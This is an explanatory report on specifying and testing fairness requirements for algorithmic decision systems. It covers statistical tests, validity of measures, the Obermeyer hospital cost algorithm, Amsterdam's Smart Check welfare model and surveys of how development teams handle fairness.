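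### Testing language models

Language models accept free text, so the tester changes a sentence where Themis would change a field. The usual approach is metamorphic testing, which checks how two outputs relate when the correct output is unknown. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' letters and recommend a decision. The tester adds "I am a 60-year-old woman" to a letter and expects the same recommendation.

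*GenFair* (2025) generated tests for GPT-4.0 and Llama 3.0 by adding, removing, negating or substituting attributes such as sex, race and age, then analysed the tone of the responses. Both models are now old, but the method works with any model that accepts text. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes small changes to the input of small language models that look up documents before answering. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) uses the approach to reduce bias as well as to find it. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the field, including the use of language models to write the tests.

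Random variation is a bigger problem here than with ordinary programs. Suppose a model recommends approval 70 per cent of the time for a particular letter, whatever the applicant's sex. Two single runs will disagree with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%,

so an impartial model would fail almost half of these tests. *GenFair* collected one response per test and described the models' settings as deterministic. But it also reported a temperature of 0.7, and at that setting answers normally vary. A tester should run both versions of the letter many times and compare how often the model recommends approval.

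The requirement should also specify which part of the answer must stay the same. If an applicant mentions that she uses a wheelchair, a good reply might tell her which branches have a ramp. A test that compared whole replies would count this as unequal treatment, while one that compared only the recommendations would not.

### Checking real decisions

Before release, a lender can run its program on past applications and compare the results for different groups. After release, the lender can compare its actual decisions across those groups. The later check is more realistic, because loan officers may overrule the program and the mix of applicants may change, but by then the program has already affected people.

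Suppose a requirement says that one group's approval rate must be at least 0.8 times the other's. The lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, so the ratio is 0.83 and the lender seems to pass. But another set of similar applicants would give a slightly different ratio. With approval rates a and b and n people in each group, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √((1 − a)/(na) + (1 − b)/(nb))).

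With 200 people per group, the interval runs from 0.70 to 1.00, so the data are compatible with both equal treatment and a clear breach. Whether the lender passes depends on how the requirement treats uncertainty. The table shows the results under three possible rules for this lender and for a second one that approves 45 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.75.

| Ratio | People per group | 95% interval | Rule: the ratio itself must reach 0.8 | Rule: pass unless the whole interval is below 0.8 | Rule: pass only if the whole interval is above 0.8 |
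|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 200 | 0.70 to 1.00 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.83 | 2,000 | 0.79 to 0.88 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.83 | 5,000 | 0.80 to 0.86 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.62 to 0.91 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 0.75 | 2,000 | 0.71 to 0.80 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

If a requirement specifies only "at least 0.8", the lender can choose the rule for passing after seeing the results. Ignoring the interval is simple, but many close cases will then pass or fail by chance. Passing every lender whose breach is unproven rewards keeping few records, since the second lender passes with 200 people per group and fails with 2,000. A third result, "unresolved", which requires the lender to collect more evidence by a fixed date, is a reasonable compromise between making the tester prove a breach and making the lender prove compliance.

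### Small and intersecting groups

Some groups are too small for any pattern of decisions to count as evidence. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate this limit for the usual 5 per cent significance level in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a program refuses 30 per cent of all applicants, it has to refuse at least six members of a group of ten before the difference is significant. If it refuses 90 per cent of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even when the program refuses every one of them.

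Intersecting groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority, quickly become small. A lender with 2,000 applicants might have 60 from a minority that makes up 3 per cent of the population. Dividing them by two sexes and four age bands leaves an average of 7.5 people in each group.

The lender cannot safely ignore groups defined by both race and sex, because comparing approval rates by race and by sex separately can miss discrimination entirely. Suppose equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men apply. The lender approves 40 per cent of black women and white men, and 60 per cent of black men and white women. The approval rate is then 50 per cent for women, men, black applicants and white applicants.

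Testing more groups produces more false alarms, just as testing every month does. If 40 groups are each tested at the 5 per cent significance level, a perfectly fair program will produce two false alarms on average. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each group, but that correction makes discrimination against the smallest groups even harder to prove.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues use different calculations for large and small groups. If there are at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they start from a neutral assumption about the approval rates, update it with the data, and simulate many plausible values of the gap between them. If the middle 95 per cent of these values excludes zero, they report a violation.

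A fairness requirement needs a threshold for how large a gap between groups matters. Statistical significance tests have been proposed as a replacement for arbitrary thresholds, but they don't measure whether a gap is large enough to matter. With a million people in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points could be statistically significant, though few people would call it serious. A gap of 30 points in a group of eight probably would not be significant. The test should be used to show whether the data are good enough to judge the gap against the threshold.

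Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues are right to criticise an older measure that multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. Under that measure, a gap of 40 points for a group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants counts as only 0.4 points, so a system could treat the smallest groups worst and still pass the test.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes measuring "significant excess", the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. If the observed gap is 20 points and the interval runs from 5 to 35, the excess is 5. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero. This measure prevents noisy figures from looking like serious discrimination, but a zero may mean that the program is fair or that the group is too small to tell. A zero for a small group should therefore count as unresolved.

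The paper also uses statistical evidence to decide which gaps a model should correct during training. This avoids reducing the model's accuracy to remove differences that arose by chance. But it can also leave a small group's real disadvantage almost uncorrected.

When a group has only eight applicants, a bank should read all eight files and ask whether an officer would have decided a similar case differently. The test generator Themis can also make up thousands of applications from members of the group. These methods could find a rule that causes a difference in approval rates, but they would not prove that the rates are equal.

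### When nobody recorded the characteristic

A statistical check requires the tester to know who belongs to which group, but the law limits the collection of sensitive data, and applicants can decline to provide it. The bank can invite applicants to provide it voluntarily after each decision, or ask only a random sample. It can also use generated tests, which don't require any real person's ethnicity but will not reveal the effects of proxies.

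Another option is to estimate the characteristic. A common method combines a person's surname and address with census figures to calculate how likely they are to belong to each ethnic group. An estimate of a person's ethnicity may itself be sensitive data, so estimation does not necessarily avoid the legal limits. Estimation also adds errors that a larger sample cannot remove.

Consider again the lender that approves 60 per cent of group A and 45 per cent of group B. The true ratio is 0.75, which breaches the requirement. Suppose that the groups are the same size and that the method assigns 80 per cent of each group correctly. The approval rates in the estimated groups are then

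A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57%
B: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48%.

The ratio is now 0.84, and the lender passes. Mixing the groups has made them look more alike.

If the tester knows the error rates, and the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, the tester can correct the gap. In this example, dividing the observed gap of nine points by 0.6 gives the true gap of 15 points. But the correction magnifies random error, so the tester needs almost three times as many people to achieve the same precision.

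Errors in identifying who belongs to a group can exaggerate a disparity if they are related to the decision. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.83, which meets the requirement. Half of group B lives in a poor district where the approval rate is 40 per cent, and the other half lives elsewhere and has a rate of 60 per cent. A method that relies on addresses might recognise only the people in the district as members of B. It would then compare 40 per cent with 60 per cent and report a ratio of 0.67, so the lender would fail the test despite meeting the requirement.

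The bank should compare its estimates of applicants' ethnicity with the answers of a random sample of applicants who state their own, and check the errors separately for approvals and refusals. The requirement should name the estimation method so that the bank can't try several and report the one that gives the best ratio. It should also include the method's errors in the interval around the ratio.

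### Monitoring after release

A program that passes before release can fail later because the applicants, the economy or the program itself has changed. FairMon, the monitoring tool from Baumeister and colleagues, plots the rates on a graph and marks violations in red. The user can set it to cover the system's whole history or only a recent period.

The period over which a gap is measured can determine whether anyone notices a problem. Suppose the gap between two groups is two points for 24 months and jumps to 12 points in the next month, with the same number of applicants each month. Over all 25 months, the gap is only 2.4 points, well within a five-point limit. The latest month alone shows the 12-point gap, but it contains one twenty-fifth of the data, so its confidence interval is about five times as wide. A bank could use the recent period to trigger an investigation and a longer one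 to judge whether its system met the requirement.

The right period also depends on how many decisions a system makes. Instagram sends about 5.5 million records of moderation decisions to an EU database each day, according to Baumeister and colleagues, so a single day may be enough to compare large groups. A regional bank with 100 applications a day might need a year. When an alarm sounds, the bank should check whether the mix of applicants has changed as well as what the program did, since a different mix can change the rates on its own.

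## Systems that meet their fairness requirement and still discriminate

Monitoring alerts a bank only when its system breaches the written fairness requirement. If that requirement measures the wrong thing, covers too little of the process or relies on outdated facts, the system can pass every test and still discriminate against people because of their ethnicity or sex. Engineers tend to discover these validation failures late because the test results look good.

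### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-documented case is the American hospital program that used cost as a measure of medical need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They could see the program's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely can.

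The program used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital used this prediction as a risk score. Patients in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for a scheme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

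If the hospital had required black and white patients with the same score to have about the same costs the following year, the program would have passed. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5 per cent they were $35,541 and $34,059. But the program would have failed a requirement that patients with the same score be about equally ill. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. At any given score, black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

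The two results differ because black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with equal numbers of chronic illnesses, care for black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict something different. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the model that predicted cost.

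The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, that correcting the disparity would raise the black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This comes from a simulation that replaces healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until those at the margin are equally ill. The simulation uses data on who turned out to be ill, which no program has in advance, so 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

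### Evidence that a measure captures what matters

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a way to look for such mistakes before a system is in use. They start by distinguishing a construct, something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as medical need, from the measure that stands in for it. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it captures the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that poor reliability means random error, while poor validity means systematic error. Collecting more data reduces only random error.

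Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises mostly as short questions. The table applies them to the hospital program.

| Kind of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of medical need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, because sicker patients usually cost more |
| Content | Does it cover every relevant aspect of the construct? | No, it omits care that patients needed but did not get |
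| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Broadly, but not when comparing black and white patients |
| Discriminant | What else does it capture? | Access to care |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts? | Yes, a model trained on cost also finds many patients with chronic illnesses |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what people already know about the construct? | Partly: black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses on average, but only 12% higher costs |
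| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Fewer black patients get extra care |

As a measure of need, cost does well on face and predictive validity, which a busy team would probably check first. To find the problem, the team would have needed to compare cost with a second measure of need within each ethnic group.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has recorded. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so their records may be missing more illnesses. How valid a measure is depends on its use and is a matter of degree, so a hospital could reasonably use cost to plan its budget but not to choose patients.

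The bank's requirement about applicants who "would repay" needs the same scrutiny. The bank defines repayment as having no payment more than 90 days late in two years. It could check whether this measure agrees with another sign of reliability, such as rent payments, in each ethnic group. It could also check whether the measure reflects anything besides the customer's reliability. If branch staff phone long-standing customers before a payment is due but do not phone recent immigrants, the repayment figures partly reflect that difference in treatment.

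### Requirements that leave out part of the setting

Even a requirement that uses a valid measure can fail to prevent discrimination if its scope is wrong. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps", mistakes that developers make when they separate a program from its social setting. Each can lead developers to write a requirement that a system can meet without being fair.

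The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that determines the result. A requirement about the hospital program's scores would not cover the doctors who decide on most enrolments. Those doctors hardly corrected the scores. Among patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors correct a small part of the bias, but their significance test gives a p-value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be chance.

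The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting it does not fit. If the bank copies its definition of repayment from personal loans to farm loans, it will count farmers who pay after the harvest as defaulters. Approval rates among people who "would repay" could then be equal across ethnic groups even if the bank wrongly excluded most of one group's farmers.

The formalism trap means treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Ramadan and colleagues illustrate it with COMPAS. The bank could stay within its five-point limit and still refuse an applicant over a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. If the applicant has no way to correct the record, most people would call that unfair, but the unfairness would not show up in approval rates.

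Teams can also copy the wrong formula. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for people who develop AI systems for the city, correctly describes equalised odds in words, but the formula printed below the description calculates predictive value. A tester who used that formula would be checking a different definition of fairness.

The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change their behaviour once the system is in use. The handbook's example is hiring software that alters the balance of power in a human resources department. An employer might require a recruiter to review every rejection. If recruiters must explain in writing whenever they disagree with the software, they may start approving its rejections without reading the CVs, and the log would still record every rejection as reviewed.

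Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be software. A team that requires a program to select welfare applicants for investigation fairly has already assumed that a program should select them. The handbook tells developers to ask how to solve the problem before asking whether machine learning can help. This is good advice, but requirements templates usually have no field for that first question.

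### Fair components in an unfair bank

The framing trap is especially easy to fall into when different teams build different parts of a system. In Ramadan and colleagues' banking example, the money-laundering check produces a score based partly on nationality and passes it to the program that sets credit lines.

Suppose the money-laundering check adds 20 points to the score of anyone born in certain countries, and the credit program takes €50 off the credit line for each point. An applicant born in one of those countries will get a credit line €1,000 smaller than an otherwise identical applicant born elsewhere. A tester who examines only the credit program will not find this, because the program has no birthplace field to change. Its specification assumes that none of its inputs depends on nationality, which Zave and Jackson would call a domain property, and the money-laundering check makes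 that assumption false. The tester would find the problem by changing the birthplace on the original application and running both programs.

Two components can also discriminate in combination even when neither passes information to the other. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a bank lends only to people who pass two checks.

| People who pass | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
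| Money-laundering check | 80 | 80 |
| Credit check | 80 | 80 |
| Both | 80 | 60 |

In group A, the same 20 people fail both checks. In group B, 20 people fail one check and a different 20 fail the other. Each team can truthfully report that its component treats the groups equally, but the bank's overall pass rates for the two groups differ by 20 points. The gap depends on how the failures overlap, and neither team can see that from its own figures. This is why Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, whom Ramadan and colleagues quote, call fairness "a property of the software composed into its system".

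A good design can also limit the harm from a biased component. *Building Fair Products*, a set of slides for the university course Machine Learning in Production, gives the example of a plagiarism detector. One version announces that it has detected and reported cheating. Another tells the student that the answer seems too perfect and offers a different exercise. If the detector wrongly flags non-native speakers more often than others, the second version does them much less harm, even though its error rates are the same.

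The slides recommend setting requirements for the whole system first, then dividing them among the components and making someone responsible for each. The bank could apply its fairness requirement to final credit lines and keep the money-laundering score out of the credit program, but it would still have to test the whole process. If the money-laundering check delays the accounts of foreign-born customers by several months, those customers will have a shorter history with the bank, and the credit program may give them lower credit lines as a result.

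Ramadan and colleagues describe the two components as a common design in banking, but they do not measure a disparity at a real bank. Their example explains how fair components can produce discrimination, but it does not show how often this happens.

### The fairness definition behind Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and its developers tried hard to make it fair. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated, and avoid bias. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports what Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw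 learned about the project after the city gave them its documents and several versions of the model.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

The city defined fairness as an equal "false positive share" across groups, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The handbook's decision tree leads to this measure if the developers care about errors, trust the labels in their data, regard an investigation as a punishment, and want to protect everyone in a group equally. The city rejected the false discovery rate, the share of the model's flags that are wrong, because it thought that measure concerned efficiency more than the effect on vulnerable groups.

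Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the original model under four measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
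| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The gap is 4 points under the city's measure and 18 points under the third. With a limit of five points, the same model would pass under the city's measure and fail under the third. The city's measure shows a smaller gap because it divides by everyone, including people who merited investigation, and the data contained more such people among non-Dutch applicants.

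This would matter less if the labels were reliable, but the city admitted that deciding who should be investigated was partly subjective. If caseworkers were too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as suspicious, some of the model's wrong flags would be counted as correct. The handbook's advice that developers can generally trust the labels in most datasets was poor guidance for a project like this.

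### Who approved Smart Check and who objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-person committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Officials presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In response, the city reduced the number of variables and removed age.

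The council still opposed the project, writing in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued anyway and told its elected councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

### The bias tests and the pilot

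In May 2022, the city tested the model on recent applications. Investigators checked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

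The developers then reweighted the training data. Among people who had merited investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and they did the reverse among people who had not. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share, so the model met its fairness requirement for nationality.

Other gaps grew, both in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls the trade-off involving false discovery rates mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong, because the impossibility results concern only exact equality.

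The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

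One fairly clear cause of the extra investigations is the training data, in which more than half of the people had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data tends to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have solved this.

The reversal is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. Chance may also have contributed, depending on how many people the model flagged. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, the 95 per cent interval for the gap would include zero. With rates of 30 per cent for men and 36.6 per cent for women, it would not.

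Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about twelve more months to improve it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

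### Whether anyone can specify fairness

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks that Smart Check failed because nobody can engineer fairness. He argued that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, that fixing this might still leave migrant women in certain postcodes worse off, and so on. He also doubts that a government should be allowed to use past data to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) similarly concludes that governments' use of risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations, particularly in policing, social security and migration.

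Some critics of these systems object less strongly. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), a commission that examined Rotterdam's welfare profiling accepts it under strict conditions and judges each variable separately. The commission would allow more variables if the checks were meant to offer people help.

The main reply to de Zwart is that Amsterdam's explicit requirement made the failures detectable. The city knew about the bias against migrants before the model affected anyone, and it discovered the reversal within months of starting the pilot. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists had to find the model's bias against groups including women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch.

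The hospital program supports this reply, with a qualification. Fairness could be specified in this case, since a requirement about illness would have exposed the gap and changing the target greatly reduced it. But the program would have passed an explicit requirement about cost. Such a requirement would have seemed normal, because the Society of Actuaries used cost to judge the accuracy of ten widely used programs, including this one. Writing the requirement down helps only if somebody also checks that it measures the right thing. The bank's two components also support the reply, because a requirement for the whole process would catch what the separate tests miss.

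Smart Check's effect on parents supports de Zwart's point that no set of measures can guarantee fairness. The city's bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children, and the journalists found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag those who did. Any list of groups will leave some out. This is a reason to keep looking for missing groups after release, but it does not make the measures useless.

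The Participation Council's objection is more serious because no change in error rates would have answered it. The council thought the city should not run the experiment at all. This view is easy to write as a requirement that the city not use a risk score to decide whom to investigate, and a tester could check it in an afternoon. Amsterdam had the council's answer 20 months before it stopped the pilot, but treated it as feedback on the design even though the council had rejected the requirement behind the design.

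After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, points out that nobody had tried to correct that bias systematically. The city promised a report on the bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

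## What development teams do about fairness requirements

Few of the teams that researchers have interviewed go as far as Amsterdam did in defining fairness and testing for it.

### Early evidence from large companies

In *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) reported the first systematic study of what commercial teams need to make machine learning fairer. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then anonymously surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were.

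*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) summarizes a finding that academic research did not match what practitioners needed. Researchers concentrated on metrics and on algorithms that remove bias, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting data and with checking for bias when they knew little about their users' demographics.

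Some interviewees in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* asked what fairness meant. The paper's definition covered any case where a system performs differently for different groups in ways people may consider undesirable. This includes discrimination, but also an app that works badly on old phones. The study is therefore better evidence about uneven quality in general than about protected characteristics.

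The obstacles to fairness work were already partly organisational in 2019. Cramer, Holstein and colleagues (2019), in *FAT\* 2019 Translation Tutorial*, listed the challenges of involving stakeholders, gathering data, finding resources and deciding which goals take priority.

### What practitioners mean by fairness

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness by the quality of the data, ten by how the model behaves, and four as an ethical responsibility.

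Practitioners who talked about data often wanted it to be "balanced", which can refer either to the outcomes in the data or to the groups of people in it. One health researcher worried that his data contained more patients than healthy people. That can make a model less accurate, but it does not show that the model treats men and women differently, and a data set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people could still include hardly any women. An engineer in Ecuador described a problem much closer to discrimination. Her company used data from the United States, and the model kept making mistakes with black people in Ecuador.

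A researcher working on smart cities offered the fairness requirement that the model must predict traffic consistently on all types of road. A tester could check this more easily than most of the vague requirements in the literature. But it would protect people from discrimination only if some group depended on a particular type of road.

A few interviewees confused fairness with accuracy. One said that a model for Covid-19 data is fair if its accuracy is above 80 per cent. To see the problem, suppose a lender has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and its program makes the right decision for 95 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B. Its overall accuracy is

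0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

The lender passes comfortably, although it makes the wrong decision for 40 per cent of group B.

Organisations' public documents define fairness in terms closer to discrimination law. Nguyen and colleagues took 686 extracts from their 65 non-academic documents, and 78 of these defined fairness requirements. Non-discrimination or equal treatment was one of the two most common definitions, with 18 extracts, and another 13 referred to sensitive attributes such as gender, race or disability. Someone who read only these documents would probably overestimate how often developers think of discrimination when they talk about fairness.

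### Written requirements and measurements

Ten of the 26 interviewees said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements. One explained that everything went through internal meetings. Eleven used shared platforms such as Google Docs or Jira, a program for tracking development tasks. If a requirement exists only in people's memories, testers have no wording to check against, and the requirement may be lost when somebody leaves.

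Most of the requirements came from looking at data. Ten interviewees described noticing a problem in the data, such as an imbalance, and turning it into a requirement, while only two described stakeholders or experts defining what was fair. Ten consulted other people when collecting requirements, but mentioned mainly supervisors, clients, experts and colleagues. The people the software would judge hardly appear in the published answers.

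Only three of the 26 interviewees used explicit fairness metrics. Twelve had little or no fairness evaluation, and eleven relied on ordinary performance metrics such as accuracy. A later table in the same paper gives these counts as two, eight and sixteen.

An earlier survey, *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering* (Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues, 2023), gives a much more favourable picture. Of 117 practitioners questioned in May and June 2023, 86 said they had used at least one of the main families of fairness definitions in a real project. The difference is probably due largely to who answered. The survey excluded 32 people because they had never worked on a project where fairness was critical, whereas the interviewers required only experience with AI. Ticking a box next to a definition is also easier than describing how one used it. The respondents came from Prolific, which pays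 people to take part in studies, and the researchers discarded about two in five submissions as unsuitable or unreliable. Neither sample can establish what share of all teams measure fairness.

A team can have an ethics document that covers fairness and still have no fairness requirement. A computer vision developer in Canada told Boufaied and colleagues that a regulatory specialist had prepared such a document. The developer knew that the data came mostly from Hispanic people, but the team had no fairness requirement, no technique for promoting fairness and no metric except accuracy. The document may have satisfied the project's approvers, but it gave the developer nothing to build or test.

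Fairness measurements can also mislead. Another interviewee's team asked a chatbot the same question on behalf of Christian and Muslim users and considered the chatbot fair if the results were equal. The team also rephrased queries many times and selected the wordings for which sensitive attributes affected the chatbot's responses least. This is a reasonable fix if the product sends only those wordings to the model, but if customers type their own questions, the team has only made the test easier to pass.

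### The stage at which organisations act

Nguyen and colleagues also looked at when organisations deal with fairness. They found 202 extracts on this, and the table shows the five most common categories.

| What organisations describe | Extracts | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing bias while training or adjusting a model | 55 | 23 |
| Monitoring and evaluating fairness | 31 | 22 |
| Collecting and preparing data | 30 | 19 |
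| Requirements and policy principles | 14 | 10 |
| Testing for fairness | 9 | 7 |

A study of 65 documents concludes that organisations mostly react to unfairness during or after the development of a model and pay less attention to requirements. The number of extracts exaggerates this pattern, because one long technical article about reducing bias can supply many extracts. By number of documents, model training is barely ahead of monitoring, but requirements and policy are still well behind, with ten of the 65.

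The categories are also rather loose. One of the researchers' own examples of fairness monitoring is an extract about keeping automatically generated system logs for a specified period. Such logs might help investigate discrimination, but keeping them is a general duty, and the extract does not mention fairness. The coders agreed with each other fairly well, so the counts are reliable, but their agreement does not show that the extracts they counted are about fairness.

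More fundamentally, these documents are limited to what organisations and commentators chose to publish in English and a Google search found in July 2025. A company could publish excellent advice about requirements and not follow it, or keep a detailed requirements document that no outsider sees.

### Fairness against deadlines and features

Boufaied and colleagues asked how teams balance fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen of the 26 interviewees described fairness as excluded from these decisions, six as negotiable, and four as a core value. Two of those four said they would extend a deadline to deal with fairness. One interviewee who treated it as negotiable would deliver on time and tell the customer which fairness problems remained. The customer could then object, but the people affected by the software might not hear about the problems.

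Interviewees also usually prioritized new features over fairness, which one of them called "a cherry on top of the cake". Sixteen put new features first, five put fairness first or gave both equal weight, three neglected fairness entirely, and two said it depended on the feature.

Some practitioners explained why fairness lost out to other priorities. The Canadian developer said there was no trade-off because there was no fairness requirement. A data science manager in North America said his team kept a dedicated document of fairness and ethics requirements, calculated several fairness metrics, and broke down results by gender, age and region. Yet he too said that fairness would lose priority unless somebody explicitly framed it as a product requirement. These answers support writing fairness requirements, but they also suggest that a separate document is not enough and that the requirements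 have to be on the same list as the features the client is paying for.

The survey by Ferrara and colleagues had similar results. Respondents compared fairness with six other qualities, including accuracy and security, in up to 16 fields, and usually ranked fairness lower. In medicine and health they considered it much less important than most of the other qualities, which is worrying given what happened when an American hospital used cost to measure need. In law, they ranked fairness above accuracy. But respondents answered only for the groups of fields they felt confident about, so the medical result comes from 14 people and the legal one from 17.

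Only three interviewees worked in finance or banking, so the figure of 16 in 26 is not the share of lenders that ignore discrimination. Others worked on wireless communication or satellite images, where there may be nobody to discriminate against. Most belonged to teams of four to twelve people, so the results may not apply to large companies with specialist ethics staff. But the study may also overstate how much teams do about fairness. Boufaied and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and people interested in fairness were probably more likely to volunteer. Interviewees also had a reason to make their work sound more responsible than it was.

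Comparing these interviews with those from 2019 cannot show whether practice has improved or worsened, because the earlier interviewees worked for major companies and the later ones mostly in small teams.

### Team diversity and the choice of requirements

A company might get fairer requirements by changing who chooses them. Magalhães and colleagues tested this with 54 software engineering and computer science students in 27 random pairs. Each pair spent about an hour ranking 24 user stories for software that assesses loan applications. One story would add scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods. Another would have the software consider alternative evidence about customers with little credit history, which would help the recent immigrants in the lending example.

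Three reviewers had agreed in advance that eight stories promoted fairness, eight put it at risk and eight did neither. The students, who did not know these labels, scored each story from 1 (very low priority or do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Afterwards they privately answered questions about their gender, race, sexual orientation, disability and other characteristics. The researchers compared 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ student with 14 pairs in which both students identified as heterosexual.

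| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting stories scored 4, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky stories scored 1, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
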